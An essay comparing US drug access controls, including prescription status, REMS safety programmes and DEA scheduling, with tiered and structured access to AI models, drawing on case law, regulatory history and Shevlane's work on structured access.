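# Prescription status, REMS and drug scheduling as models for tiered access to AI models

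## How access to drugs and to AI models is restricted

Tiered access means offering a product on different terms to different people, with stricter terms where the product could do more harm. The United States restricts medicines this way. Anyone can buy aspirin in a shop without a prescription, but an antibiotic pill requires one from a doctor. For a small number of drugs, the doctor, the pharmacy and the patient must all enrol in a safety programme before the first dose ships. Two federal agencies run most of the system. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines for sale and can attach conditions to them, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) polices drugs that people abuse. Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to sort their users in a similar way, and the drug system provides a long record of the results of such sorting.

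### The ladder of drug access

Over-the-counter (OTC) drugs are the least restricted. Consumers can get them "without the intervention of a health care professional" (FDA, *Small Business Assistance*), and nobody checks the buyer. The FDA controls the product instead. Many OTC drugs follow a monograph, a kind of "recipe book" of acceptable ingredients, doses and labels (FDA, *Prescription Drugs and Over-the-Counter (OTC) Drugs*), and a company can sell a product that follows one without first seeking the agency's approval. In December 2024 the FDA (2024) issued a rule for a slightly more restricted category, which adds a check that no professional carries out. A company could sell certain drugs without a prescription if it added a condition, such as a questionnaire that helps customers work out whether the drug is right for them.

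Under the U.S. Code (2010), a drug requires a prescription if it is unsafe to use without a licensed practitioner's supervision because of its toxicity, other potential for harm, method of use, or the "collateral measures" its use requires. The FDA can also require a prescription when it approves a drug. The practitioner judges whether the drug suits the patient, and a pharmacist checks the prescription before dispensing the drug. No agency reviews individual prescriptions beforehand.

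Some drugs need safeguards beyond a prescription. A risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) is a safety programme that the FDA can require of a drug's maker when the label alone would leave the risks too high. Congress created REMS in 2007, and the FDA uses them sparingly. *FDA officials discuss REMS transparency efforts* (Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, 2024) reported 67 active programmes out of 312 in all, which implies that most have ended. A mild REMS only supplies information, such as a leaflet for patients or letters to doctors. A strict one controls the supply chain so that the drug reaches only patients with prescriptions from authorised physicians or pharmacies, under set conditions (Congressional Research Service, 2017). Regulators call the binding conditions elements to assure safe use (ETASU).

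Zyprexa Relprevv, a long-acting injection for schizophrenia, can cause a serious reaction that may include delirium or coma. The FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* puts the chance of this reaction at less than 1 percent per injection. Because symptoms appeared within three hours in clinical studies, only certified facilities that can watch patients for at least that long and treat any reaction may give the injection.

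Controlled substances are drugs with a potential for abuse or dependence, which federal law sorts into five schedules, from V (the least potential for abuse) up to I. Patients can still obtain drugs in Schedules II to V through a practitioner, but everyone else who handles the drugs faces more scrutiny. For example, businesses that deal in a Schedule III product must typically register with the DEA, keep records and inventories, and secure their stock, according to Mondaq's legal summary *DOJ Announces Controlled Substances Act Scheduling Changes For FDA-Approved Marijuana*. The U.S. Code's *21 USC 829* prohibits refills of prescriptions for Schedule II drugs. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, anyone who knowingly fills an invalid prescription for a controlled substance, including a pharmacist, faces penalties along with the person who wrote it.

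Schedule I is the most restrictive tier. The DEA's *Controlled Substance Schedules* defines it as covering substances with no currently accepted medical use, no accepted safety even under medical supervision, and a high potential for abuse. Heroin is the standard example. Doctors cannot prescribe these substances, and lawful use is effectively limited to researchers registered with the DEA, so the agency itself vets users.

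The ladder is a simplification, because REMS and scheduling come from different laws with different purposes, and a drug can fall under either or both. Scheduling deals with abuse and dependence, while a REMS deals with a specific serious risk that the FDA has identified, which may have nothing to do with abuse. For example, a codeine cough syrup in Schedule V, one of the examples in the DEA's *Drug Scheduling*, is higher on the ladder than Zyprexa Relprevv, which has a REMS, but is much easier to get.

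The same substance can fall under more than one schedule. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved marijuana products to Schedule III if they had FDA approval or came under a state medical licence. Other marijuana stayed in Schedule I, as Mondaq notes. The schedule therefore depends on who made the product and how it reaches people.

### Who does the checking

According to the FDA's *Roles of Different Participants in REMS*, the agency decides whether a drug needs a REMS, sometimes after consulting outside experts. It then notifies the sponsor, the company that holds the drug's approval, which drafts a programme and submits it. Once the FDA approves the programme, the sponsor must run it. The FDA therefore imposes its requirements on the sponsor alone. The strict programmes also bind doctors and pharmacists, because those who haven't signed up can't prescribe or dispense the drug.

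A sponsor may run its programme directly or hire an outside firm. HL7's *US Medication Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS) FHIR IG*, a technical guide from a health data standards body, calls whoever runs the programme the REMS administrator. The administrator's main tool is a registry, a central database of enrolled patients, certified prescribers and certified pharmacies.

Prescribers in a strict programme may have to take training and pass a test on it, counsel patients, enrol them and order laboratory tests. The FDA calls pharmacists "the last checkpoint before patients receive their medication". They look up the patient and the doctor on a website or by phoning a call centre, and in some programmes the pharmacy's software sends the query. The FDA, the sponsor or a third party may audit the pharmacy afterwards. Patients sign forms, take tests and sometimes join the registry,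 and they may have to go without the drug until their paperwork is complete. The DEA is involved only if the drug is also a controlled substance.

### One prescription from doctor to patient

Sodium oxybate, which Jazz Pharmaceuticals sells as Xyrem, involves nearly all of these parties. It treats daytime sleepiness and cataplexy (a sudden loss of muscle tone while awake) in people with narcolepsy, but it can also slow their breathing. It is the sodium salt of gamma-hydroxybutyrate (GHB), a drug that criminals have used in sexual assaults. GHB is in Schedule I, while the approved medicine is in Schedule III and carries a strict REMS, according to the FDA's *Xyrem (sodium oxybate) Information*. The programme therefore guards against both injury to the patient and diversion, the movement of a lawfully made product to people who are not allowed to have it.

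Before writing any prescription, the doctor takes the programme's training, agrees to report adverse events and becomes a certified prescriber. The doctor then screens and counsels the patient and fills in an enrolment form, which the patient signs to confirm the counselling.

To send the prescription, the doctor needs an account for prescribing controlled substances electronically, and Jazz Pharmaceuticals asks for the doctor's DEA number at registration. *Prescribe XYWAV*, the company's guide for a related drug in the same programme, instructs the doctor to sign with both a passphrase and a one-time code from a separate device. The prescription then goes to a certified pharmacy, and no ordinary retail pharmacy stocks the drug.

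Most of the work falls to that pharmacy, for which the FDA lists thirteen duties, compared with a single line for the prescriber. Its staff confirm that doctor and patient are both enrolled, that the prescription details are correct and that the patient has no other active prescription for the drug. They also review the patient's other medicines and any earlier reports of abuse. A pharmacist goes through a counselling checklist with the patient. Jazz Pharmaceuticals' *Getting XYWAV*, written for patients, says this happens by telephone. The pharmacy ships the drug overnight to the patient's address and tracks the parcel. The first shipment is limited to one month's supply and later ones to three months'.

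Supervision continues between shipments. The pharmacy must report to the sponsor any behaviour by the patient or doctor that raises a reasonable suspicion of abuse or diversion. The pharmacy or the prescriber can remove the patient from the programme, though the patient can return under certain conditions. Patients can also change doctors if the new doctor has enrolled and the prescriptions do not overlap.

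When the FDA approved Xyrem in 2002, only one central pharmacy could dispense it, according to an FDA history of the programme. The first generic version, in 2017, used several pharmacies and databases, so its makers linked them through a "switch", an electronic system that checks the same conditions in real time. The brand and generic programmes also had to query each other, since a patient could otherwise have filled a prescription in each. The brand programme is still running. In May 2025, the FDA approved changes to its forms and reminded Jazz, Xyrem's maker, of the periodic assessments it must submit.

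This system has two limits that matter to anyone who wants to copy it. First, the pharmacy checks only records. Enrolment is supposed to mean that a trained doctor has screened and taught the patient, but the database holds only a signed form, and a careless doctor's form looks the same as a careful one's. Second, direct control ends once the medicine is delivered. Nobody sees who drinks it, and the cap on each shipment mainly limits how much could be lost or diverted before the next round of checks.

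### Structured access to AI models

A developer that keeps an AI model on its own servers has more control over its use after granting access than a pharmacy has over a drug it has dispensed. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) bases a theory of AI deployment on this control. It defines structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, which the developer arranges to prevent the user from doing harm with the system and from modifying or reproducing it to escape the restrictions. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Users can work with the tool without receiving the information needed to build another.

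The definition includes both use controls and modification and reproduction controls because either would fail alone. Use controls determine who may use the system, for what purposes, and with which capabilities. Some are built into the software, such as a filter on the model's outputs, and others are part of the procedure for getting access. For example, a developer that does not want its model making medical diagnoses could try to remove medicine from the training data, or it could vet its customers and reject those who intend to use the model for diagnosis, which is close to what a REMS does. Modification and reproduction controls protect the use controls. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, making it an open-weight model, anyone can run a copy and retrain it to remove the safeguards.

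OpenAI's 2019 release of its language model GPT-2 was only a forerunner of structured access, though it is often treated as the starting point. OpenAI first shared smaller versions of the model because it believed they would be less useful for things like writing fake news articles. Shevlane classes this as selective disclosure rather than structured access. The smaller models were worse at everything, harmful or not, and people who downloaded one could alter it as they liked. His early example of structured access is GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, which OpenAI kept on its own servers and let approved users reach through a web page and a programming interface. OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe (extracting keywords from a passage), banned others (spam) and decided the rest case by case. It could watch how customers used the model, cut off those who broke the rules, and change the rules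 later.

He argues that withholding part of a model's code works no better. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users could not get replies from the chatbot unless they found substitute code online, which made it fully usable. Published information is also impossible to recall and easy to pass on. Passing on a model is equivalent to drug diversion, except that a model is not used up like a pill and can be copied indefinitely.

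Shevlane also addresses the objection that structured access concentrates power in companies with a commercial interest in the outcome. He answers that governments or independent bodies could set the terms, much as the law forbids shops to sell alcohol to minors, and that a shared hub could host many developers' models under common rules. With GPT-3, however, OpenAI itself decided whether to restrict the model, wrote the conditions and judged the applicants. Jazz runs the program that restricts access to Xyrem, but the FDA requires the program and approves its design.

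Since early 2026, AI developers have limited some models, or some model functions, to users whose identity, employer or purpose they have checked. This is vetted access, the tier of structured access most like a restricted prescription.

### The designer's tasks

The resemblance does not show that the drug rules are worth copying. An elaborate registry can prevent very little harm, and even a useful one imposes burdens. The FDA acknowledges that REMS paperwork burdens health care providers and that this could delay patients' treatment. The corresponding problem in AI is the false refusal, in which a scheme turns away a legitimate user or request. Deciding what to copy requires knowing which parts of the drug system reduced harm, what burdens they imposed, and whether they would reduce harm for AI.

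Anyone who designs or judges an access scheme has to work through a series of tasks, and American drug regulation has a record on each:

1. Decide whether users need a gatekeeper at all. Prescription-only status is the basic case.
2. Sort products into tiers, as the five schedules do for controlled substances.
3. Write the conditions of access, which for drugs means choosing the parts of a REMS.
4. Check the conditions before every release. The strictest test is isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects.
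5. Measure whether the restriction works and what it costs.
6. Loosen or end the restriction when the evidence no longer supports it, as happened with clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that long required a registry of blood tests.
7. Keep the restriction from serving other ends. Sponsors may not use safe-use conditions to block or delay generic competitors, a rule of which the FDA reminded Jazz in its 2025 letter, and the conditions on the abortion drug mifepristone have become the subject of a long political and legal fight.

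## Deciding whether users need a gatekeeper: prescription-only status

Until 1938, an American could buy any drug except a narcotic from a pharmacy without seeing a doctor. Doctors wrote prescriptions and many patients wanted them, but the law left the final decision to the buyer. When a drug is prescription-only, the patient can still refuse it but cannot obtain it without the agreement of a licensed practitioner. Stricter controls, such as certifying the prescriber under a REMS, add to this requirement.

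### How a labelling rule created the prescription class

Unrestricted access to drugs was dangerous when buyers knew little about what they were taking. Acetanilide, a fever remedy of the late nineteenth century, poisoned some users and damaged their livers and kidneys. According to an FDA history, no rule required its label to state a dose, a warning or even the active ingredient.

Congress tried to solve this problem with better labels. Section 502(f) of the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) requires drug labels to carry "adequate directions for use" and warnings against dangerous uses. The government must exempt a drug from the directions requirement where directions are "not necessary for the protection of the public health". According to *The FDA and Plan B*, Gregory Reilly's (2006) legal history of the prescription rules, the House committee that recommended the bill said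 it was not meant to restrict self-medication in any way.

The FDA nevertheless used that exemption to create the prescription class. Soon after the act passed, it issued regulations that excused manufacturers from writing directions for the public on three conditions. The package had to carry a prescription-only warning, the drug had to ship only for prescription use, and the instructions had to be ones that a layperson would not understand. A pharmacist who then sold the drug without a prescription broke the law by selling a misbranded product.

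This left manufacturers to choose which drugs carried the prescription warning. Reilly reports that they put it on many drugs that were safe for self-medication, because restricted drugs earned higher profits. Pharmacists could not tell which warnings reflected a real danger, and they illegally sold many of the safe drugs without a prescription or proper directions. In 1944 the FDA responded by defining prescription-only drugs as those that experts did not generally recognise as safe and effective without supervision. Manufacturers had to label all other drugs for over-the-counter sale.

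Historians disagree about who wanted the restriction. Drawing on the economic historian Peter Temin, the economist Sam Peltzman says in *By Prescription Only ... or Occasionally?* (1987) that the FDA turned a law for informed choice into a limit on choice, without any factual basis. *Revisiting 'The origins of compulsory drug prescriptions'* (Marks, 1995) uses the FDA's administrative records to argue that industry proposed the 1938 regulations and that people at the time understood and accepted the reasons for them. On Marks's account, the agency spent the next decade trying to stop manufacturers from abusing the prescription label. Manufacturers' profitable use of that label on safe drugs fits his account better, and shows that a seller may welcome a gatekeeper for reasons unrelated to safety.

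### The 1951 test

The Durham-Humphrey Amendment of 1951 put the definition into statute. Its sponsors, Representative Carl Durham and Senator Hubert Humphrey, were both pharmacists, and pharmacists wanted an official list so they wouldn't have to guess which drugs required a prescription. The original bill would have let the head of the Federal Security Agency, which then included the FDA, decide which drugs to list. When a congressman asked the agency's head, Oscar Ewing, how he would decide, Ewing replied, "It is just a matter of someone's judgment." He also conceded that an administrator could list aspirin if the evidence at a hearing supported it.

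Drug manufacturers objected to giving one official so much power, and the House removed the list. Congress instead enacted a general standard that manufacturers would apply themselves and the FDA could enforce in court. That standard, the supervision test, is still in the U.S. Code. It covers a drug's toxicity and other potential for harm, its method of use (it may be hard to inject correctly, for example), and "collateral measures", such as blood tests during treatment.

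Whether a drug requires a prescription depends on how much safer a doctor's supervision would make its use. A large overdose of aspirin can kill, but supervision would do little to make an ordinary dose for a headache safer. A less poisonous drug may still require a prescription if the patient cannot diagnose the disease or notice early signs of harm. The statute also drops the 1944 regulation's reference to effectiveness, so the risk that buyers will waste their money on a drug is not in itself a ground for requiring a prescription.

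In 1962 Congress required the FDA to approve new nonprescription drugs and to review those already on the market. This gave the agency the power to decide which drugs need a prescription, a power that manufacturers had kept out of the 1951 law. Almost all new drugs now start as prescription-only, and the FDA applies the 1951 law's wording when a company later asks to sell one without a prescription.

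### The doctor as learned intermediary

A doctor who decides whether a patient should take a drug needs to know its risks. American courts built the learned-intermediary doctrine on this point. Under this liability rule, a manufacturer meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescriber, and has no separate duty to warn the patient. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon (2007) traces the idea to a 1948 New York case. The name comes from *Sterling Drug v. Cornish*, a federal appeals decision that later courts usually date to 1966.

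Maxine Cornish, a Kansas woman, took Sterling's drug Aralen (chloroquine phosphate) every day from November 1958 to December 1962. Doctors used it widely for arthritis, but in a small percentage of patients it destroyed part of the retina, and Cornish permanently lost much of her sight. The first medical article on the condition appeared in October 1959. Sterling added the risk to its product cards in 1960, but the jury heard that doctors did not regularly consult those cards. The company did not write to all doctors about the risk until January 1963, a month after Cornish stopped taking the drug.

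Sterling argued that it had no duty to warn a few unusually sensitive people. Courts had accepted that argument for some goods sold in shops, partly because a warning about a rare allergy is useless to buyers who don't know they have it. The appeals court held that prescription drugs were different because a doctor stood between the company and the patient. A doctor who knew the symptoms could watch for them and had an "excellent chance" of preventing the injury, especially if it developed slowly. The court upheld an $80,000 judgment against Sterling.

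The doctrine now often protects manufacturers from patients' claims, but in *Cornish* the court held the manufacturer liable partly because a doctor was involved. Its reasoning depended on the doctor being able to receive a warning and act on it. Where a doctor is unlikely to do both, the reasons for warning only the doctor are weaker, and courts have made exceptions.

Mass vaccination is the clearest of these. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc* (1968), Glynn Davis had contracted polio after taking Wyeth's polio vaccine at a mass immunisation clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. No physician there weighed the risks and benefits for each person, so the court held that Wyeth had to make sure recipients themselves were warned.

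The highest court in Massachusetts made an exception for oral contraceptives in 1985, in a case brought by a woman who said the pill had caused her stroke. It observed that women often chose the pill themselves and saw the prescriber only once a year, which left the doctor in a relatively passive role. A prescription was still legally required, but writing one might involve little medical judgment.

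Advertising raised the same problem on a larger scale. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc* (1999), Justice O'Hern wrote for New Jersey's Supreme Court about Norplant, a contraceptive made up of six small capsules that doctors implanted under the skin of the arm. The women who sued said Wyeth had advertised it to them on television and in magazines such as *Glamour* without mentioning the pain and scarring that removal could cause. At that stage of the case, the court had to assume their account was true.

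O'Hern went through the usual reasons for warning only the doctor. Courts did not want to come between doctor and patient, doctors could explain risks better, manufacturers had no good way to reach patients, and the information was complicated. He found that advertising undercut nearly all of these reasons. Companies had spent $1.3 billion on advertising prescription drugs to consumers in 1998, so they could evidently reach patients. Only a third of the 1,000 patients in a 1997 FDA survey said their doctors had told them about dangerous side effects. The court ruled that patients could sue a company that advertised to them without adequate warnings, though it would presume that FDA-approved warnings were adequate.

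Few courts have gone that far. A federal appeals court applying Texas law reached the opposite result on Norplant the same year. Shook, Hardy & Bacon (2008) reported that the vast majority of jurisdictions still applied the doctrine, though West Virginia had declined to adopt it in 2007. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law that O'Hern quotes, contains a less sweeping principle that depends on what the gatekeeper can actually do, whatever the formal rules say. A manufacturer must warn patients directly if it knows, or should realise, that doctors and other providers cannot act on the warning to make the drug safer.

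### Whether gatekeeping protects patients

The argument for a prescription requirement is that doctors know more than patients, so patients should come to less harm when doctors decide. Peltzman tested this with data from 1970 to 1980. He compared nine middle-income places that enforced their prescription laws, including Argentina, Spain and Japan, with thirteen where pharmacies sold nearly everything over the counter, including Chile, Mexico and Thailand.

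He found no sign that enforcement reduced deaths from poisoning. Average death rates were essentially the same in both groups. The places with enforcement were richer, and richer places tend to have fewer poisonings, so he would have expected them to have lower death rates. After adjusting for such differences, he estimated that enforcement increased poisoning deaths by 50 to 100 percent.

In Peltzman's explanation, someone who treats an illness alone may avoid a strong drug out of caution. A prescription rule leaves that person fewer drugs to buy without a doctor, which makes seeing one more attractive, and the doctor may recommend the strong drug. The doctor's advice makes that drug safer, but the drug can still be more dangerous than the mild remedy the patient would otherwise have bought. Peltzman's consumption data fit this account. Total drug use did not differ with enforcement, but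 enforcement raised per-person use of drugs that need a prescription in the United States by more than half.

The mechanism is plausible, but the estimate of extra deaths is fragile. The unadjusted death rates were equal, so the whole effect comes from adjusting for income and other differences among only 22 places. If enforcing countries also recorded poisonings more completely, some of the extra deaths could reflect better records. Peltzman classified countries by asking people familiar with drug retailing, and he called his evidence "necessarily crude and tentative". His measure also omits many benefits of stronger drugs, such as relief from pain and disability. The study gives good reason to doubt that prescription rules automatically reduce poisoning, but much weaker reason to accept his conclusion that abolishing them would save lives.

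American history does not settle the matter either, because prescription rules and powerful new drugs spread over the same years, and their effects cannot be separated in the national trend. Peltzman notes that the accidental poisoning rate had fallen by about two-thirds in the four decades before 1938, when prescriptions were mostly voluntary and accounted for about a third of drug purchases. The rate began to rise within a decade, and by the mid-1970s it was more than double its 1938 level. He attributes the rise mainly to the many powerful new drugs introduced after the Second World War.

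The case for leaving the choice to users is weaker for antibiotics, because misuse can breed resistant bacteria that infect other people. Peltzman also compared deaths from non-viral infectious diseases. On average, places that enforced prescription rules had a quarter of the death rate of those that did not, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after he accounted for income and other factors. He suggests that people with life-threatening infections sought similar treatment under either system. This is some evidence that enforcement was not saving many lives at the time. The comparison is weak evidence about resistance, which may build up for years before it affects national death rates. A better test would track antibiotic sales and resistant infections in one country before and after it began enforcing its rules.

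Contraceptive pills allow a closer comparison, because women in American border cities such as El Paso, Texas, need a prescription at home for the kind of pill they can buy without one in Mexico. According to *Interest in Continued Use After Participation in a Study*, a paper on nonprescription pills, women who bought them in Mexico cited the cost and not having to see a doctor as reasons. The paper also cites research in which women who bought pills over the counter kept taking them longer than women with prescriptions, and continued to get preventive health screenings.

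That is evidence against the worry that women will neglect their health if they no longer need to see a doctor for the pill. It does not prove that removing the prescription requirement caused them to continue, because the women chose where to get their pills, and those willing to cross a border may already have been more determined to keep taking them. Longer use also does not show that each woman was medically suited to the pill, which is the judgment the prescriber is supposed to make.

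### When the gatekeeper is paid to say yes

A prescription requirement protects patients only if prescribers are willing to refuse. Clinics known as pill mills sold opioid prescriptions for cash after little or no examination. Their customers wanted the drug and the clinics earned more with each customer, so neither had a reason to stop. Opioids were already subject to the extra controls on scheduled drugs, but those controls still relied on a practitioner's signature as evidence of medical need.

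Federal prosecutors have since brought criminal cases over online services that prescribed stimulants for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Remote care can help patients who have no doctor nearby, and it is not itself the problem. But a service that makes money only when it issues a prescription has the same incentive as a pill mill, and an online service can serve far more people than a physical clinic can.

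This kind of failure is hard to see from outside. The prescriber is licensed and the prescription is filled out correctly, so a pharmacist may notice a problem only from the pattern, such as one doctor writing the same prescription for many strangers. Ordinary doctors are also paid by the visit, and may feel some pressure to satisfy patients who can go elsewhere. The danger is greatest when the gatekeeper loses the whole fee by refusing. Paying for the assessment whatever its outcome would weaken the incentive to approve, though a clinic known for refusing could still lose customers.

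### Between open sale and a prescription

A common compromise is to require a prescription for a drug at first and drop the requirement later. After several years of prescription sales, a company can apply to the FDA to sell its drug over the counter, using evidence from the drug's use since launch. The painkiller ibuprofen made this switch in 1984. The company usually has to start the process, so a drug can stay prescription-only because nobody has applied to switch it.

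To judge a switch to over-the-counter sale, the FDA needs to know whether people can use the drug properly with only the label to guide them. The *ACCESS* study tested this for a contraceptive pill containing norgestrel, which 883 people received in a simulated over-the-counter setting for 24 weeks. They included 200 adolescents and 120 people with low health literacy. *A review of recommendations, efficacy, and patient safety for over-the-counter norgestrel* (2025) reports that 85 percent said they had taken the pill correctly on at least 85 percent of days. Because the study relied on participants' own reports and had no comparison group with prescriptions, it shows that most people thought they could manage alone, but not whether a doctor would have helped them use the pill better.

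After the pill went on sale without a prescription, *Over-the-Counter Oral Contraceptive Use and Initiation of Contraception* (2025) compared 320 people who bought it that way with 666 who got pills by prescription. Before their pharmacy visit, 26.2 percent of the over-the-counter group had been using no modern contraception, compared with 9.2 percent of the prescription group. The most common reason for choosing the nonprescription pill was not needing an appointment, followed by having no regular doctor. The groups differed in other ways too, so these figures cannot show how many people would have gone without contraception if the prescription rule had remained. But they suggest that the rule had kept the pill from people who wanted it and had trouble reaching a doctor, a group that studies recruiting patients in clinics would miss.

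A switch can also raise objections that have little to do with a drug's effect on the body. Plan B, an emergency contraceptive that works best soon after sex, became available by prescription in 1999. When its maker applied to sell it without a prescription, the FDA raised concerns that easier access would make teenagers more promiscuous and less likely to use condoms. By May 2006 the application had been pending for more than three years.

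Reilly argues that Congress meant the 1951 test to cover only medical harms. He accepts that the 1962 law widened the FDA's role enough to let it weigh some social harms, but only if they are measurable, widely accepted as harms and reasonably probable. In his view, the fears about Plan B, which is now sold without a prescription, did not meet that standard, and the agency made matters worse by not admitting that it was weighing them. His limit is sensible even for someone who reads the statute differently. Almost any product might change behaviour for the worse, so a regulator that need not show the change is likely could keep almost any product restricted.

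The FDA's 2024 rule on nonprescription drugs with an additional condition for use creates an option between prescription and ordinary over-the-counter sale for drugs whose labels alone would not ensure that buyers choose and use them correctly. For example, an online questionnaire could block the sale if the buyer's answers about other illnesses or medicines reveal a danger. This replaces the doctor's judgment with fixed questions. It is quicker and cheaper for the buyer than an appointment, and no one loses a consultation fee when the questionnaire blocks a sale, though the company that designs it still profits from sales.

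Whether the questions are enough depends on the risk. *Interest in Continued Use* cites studies showing that people can use a simple checklist to identify the conditions that make oral contraceptives unsafe for them. Buyers mostly know these facts about themselves already, and one who lies mainly endangers herself. A questionnaire would not have helped Maxine Cornish, because nobody could predict which patients would react to Aralen. She needed someone to examine her eyes while she was taking it. A questionnaire would also do little to stop a buyer who wants to abuse or resell a drug, since that person has every reason to lie.

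## Sorting products into tiers: controlled-substance scheduling

A buyer who would lie on a questionnaire may also lie to a doctor. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 adds controls that do not depend on the buyer's honesty. Every business and professional who handles a listed drug, from the factory to the pharmacy, must register with the DEA and account for their stock. Officials sort the drugs into schedules, which determine how strict these duties are.

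Congress wrote the first schedules and can still move a drug by passing a law. Otherwise the decision belongs to the Attorney General, who usually leaves it to the DEA. States keep their own schedules and can go further than federal law, as Louisiana did in 2024 when it scheduled the abortion drug mifepristone.

### How a drug gets its schedule

The DEA can start the ordinary process itself, or it can act on a petition from an interested party or a request from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department. The DEA gathers data and then asks HHS for a scientific and medical evaluation, which FDA staff prepare. The act lists eight factors to consider:

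1. The drug's actual or relative potential for abuse.
2. The scientific evidence of its effects on the body.
3. The state of scientific knowledge about it.
4. The history and current pattern of its abuse.
5. The scope, duration and significance of that abuse.
6. The risk to public health.
7. The risk that users become dependent on it.
8. Whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug already in a schedule.

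PolicyRisk's *Authority and Criteria for Classification of Substances* explains that HHS's scientific and medical findings bind the Attorney General, who must not control a drug if HHS says it should stay uncontrolled. The legal scholar Mason Marks notes in a 2025 essay for the *Yale Law Journal*'s online forum that early drafts of the act gave the Attorney General sole authority. Congress chose instead to give the health department a share of that power. In a 2024 opinion, the Justice Department's lawyers read that share narrowly, concluding that HHS's findings fully bind the DEA only until formal rulemaking begins, after which the DEA owes them significant deference.

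Three findings then determine the schedule, covering the drug's potential for abuse, whether it has a "currently accepted medical use", and how safe it is or how much dependence it causes. A Schedule II drug has a high potential for abuse, an accepted medical use and a risk of severe dependence. The act defines the lower tiers mostly by comparison. A Schedule IV drug, for example, has a low potential for abuse relative to the drugs in Schedule III. Officials therefore have to choose other drugs to compare a drug with, and their choice can affect which schedule it goes in.

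A drug with a modest potential for abuse and no accepted medical use does not fit any of the five descriptions. The DEA has generally put such drugs in Schedule I, so medical acceptance often matters more than danger. (Capability tiers for AI models would have the same gap if they mixed a model's risks with its proven usefulness.)

The act does not define accepted medical use either. For decades the DEA applied a five-part test that required, among other things, adequate and well-controlled studies proving that the drug works. When HHS reviewed marijuana in 2023, it asked instead whether licensed practitioners had widespread experience with the drug and whether credible science supported at least one use. The Justice Department concluded in its 2024 opinion that the DEA's test was too narrow. Kreit (2026) argues in the *Wake Forest Law Review* that overlooked evidence from the history of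 the two main federal drug laws also undermines the DEA's definition.

After receiving HHS's recommendation, the DEA publishes a proposed rule. People whom the rule would harm can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who recommends a decision to the head of the DEA. Opponents of the final rule can challenge it in a federal appeals court. The process is faster for new medicines: after the FDA approves a drug and HHS recommends a schedule, the DEA has 90 days to issue an interim rule that takes effect immediately. In the second half of 2026, the DEA used such rules to put cipepofol in Schedule IV and centanafadine in Schedule III.

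The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 208 substances on which the DEA took scheduling action between 2020 and 2025. High Times' *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork* reports that the law required an HHS evaluation for 95 of them, and that the DEA agreed with HHS on all 84 of those for which it had reached a final decision.

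The agreement rate does not show whether the DEA defers to the scientists or they defer to the DEA, because either side could have changed the other's mind before the recommendation went out. Marks suspects that the scientists deferred in at least one older case. When the DEA wanted MDMA (ecstasy) in Schedule I in the 1980s, HHS "merely repeated" the DEA's conclusions without consulting expert panels, according to The Regulatory Review's *Who Is Really in Charge of Drug Scheduling?* (2026).

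The GAO also found gaps in both agencies' written procedures. Mondaq's legal commentary on the delayed marijuana hearing (2026) reports that the GAO recommended that the FDA set out how its staff should judge a drug's potential for abuse, including relative to other substances. Placing a drug in the lower tiers depends on such comparisons, so without agreed criteria two careful reviewers could put the same drug in different schedules.

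### What each schedule requires

The table gives the main federal rules and the usual maximum prison terms for a first offence of illegal distribution. Sentences can be much longer if the offence involves large quantities of some drugs or results in a death, and marijuana has separate penalties.

| | I | II | III | IV | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEA registration | Separate research registration | Required for all handlers except patients | As II | As II | As II |
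| Production quotas | Yes | Yes | Generally no | Generally no | Generally no |
| Special order form | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Refills | No prescriptions | None | Five within six months | Five within six months | As the prescriber authorises |
| Storage by makers and wholesalers | Safe or vault | Safe or vault | Locked cage or similar | Locked cage or similar | Locked cage or similar |
| Maximum prison term | 20 years | 20 years | 10 years | 5 years | 1 year |

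A production quota limits the amount of a drug that manufacturers may make in a year, which caps the amount that anyone could divert. The order form, DEA Form 222 or its electronic equivalent, records each sale between registered businesses, which must also count their stock every two years. Registration is cheap for a large company. The DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), the rule that rescheduled medical marijuana, lists fees of $3,699 a year for manufacturers and $888 for three years for pharmacies and other dispensers.

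The steps between tiers are very uneven. A drug that moves from Schedule II to III is usually no longer subject to the production quota, the special order form, the vault requirement or the ban on refills. A move from III to IV changes almost nothing for a patient or a pharmacist, and mainly shortens prison terms. Confusing II with III is therefore the most serious sorting error, apart from putting a useful medicine in Schedule I.

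### Faster routes for new drugs

Ordinary scheduling can take years, much longer than a chemist needs to alter a banned molecule. Congress has responded with three shortcuts that bring drugs under control sooner by requiring less scrutiny of them.

Temporary scheduling, added in 1984, lets the DEA put a substance in Schedule I when this is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The agency considers only the three factors that deal with abuse and public health, and it must give 30 days' notice but doesn't need a full HHS evaluation. The substance must not already be in a schedule or have FDA approval (DEA, 2017). An order lasts two years, and the DEA can extend it by one year while permanent scheduling is under way.

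Permanent scheduling can take more than three years. In March 2022, the DEA asked HHS to evaluate five designer benzodiazepines (sedatives related to Valium), and in July 2023 it temporarily placed them in Schedule I. In July 2025 it still had no permanent rule and had to extend the temporary order.

The shortcut also offers only one tier, and the DEA must decide what that tier covers before the scientific evidence is complete. In 2026 the agency moved to restrict 7-hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and three related substances. 7-OH is an opioid that occurs naturally at low levels in the kratom plant, and shops sell it in concentrated form. The three related substances went into Schedule I on 26 August. HHS then reported that one of them might also occur in trace amounts in ordinary kratom, so the August order may have covered some plant products by accident.

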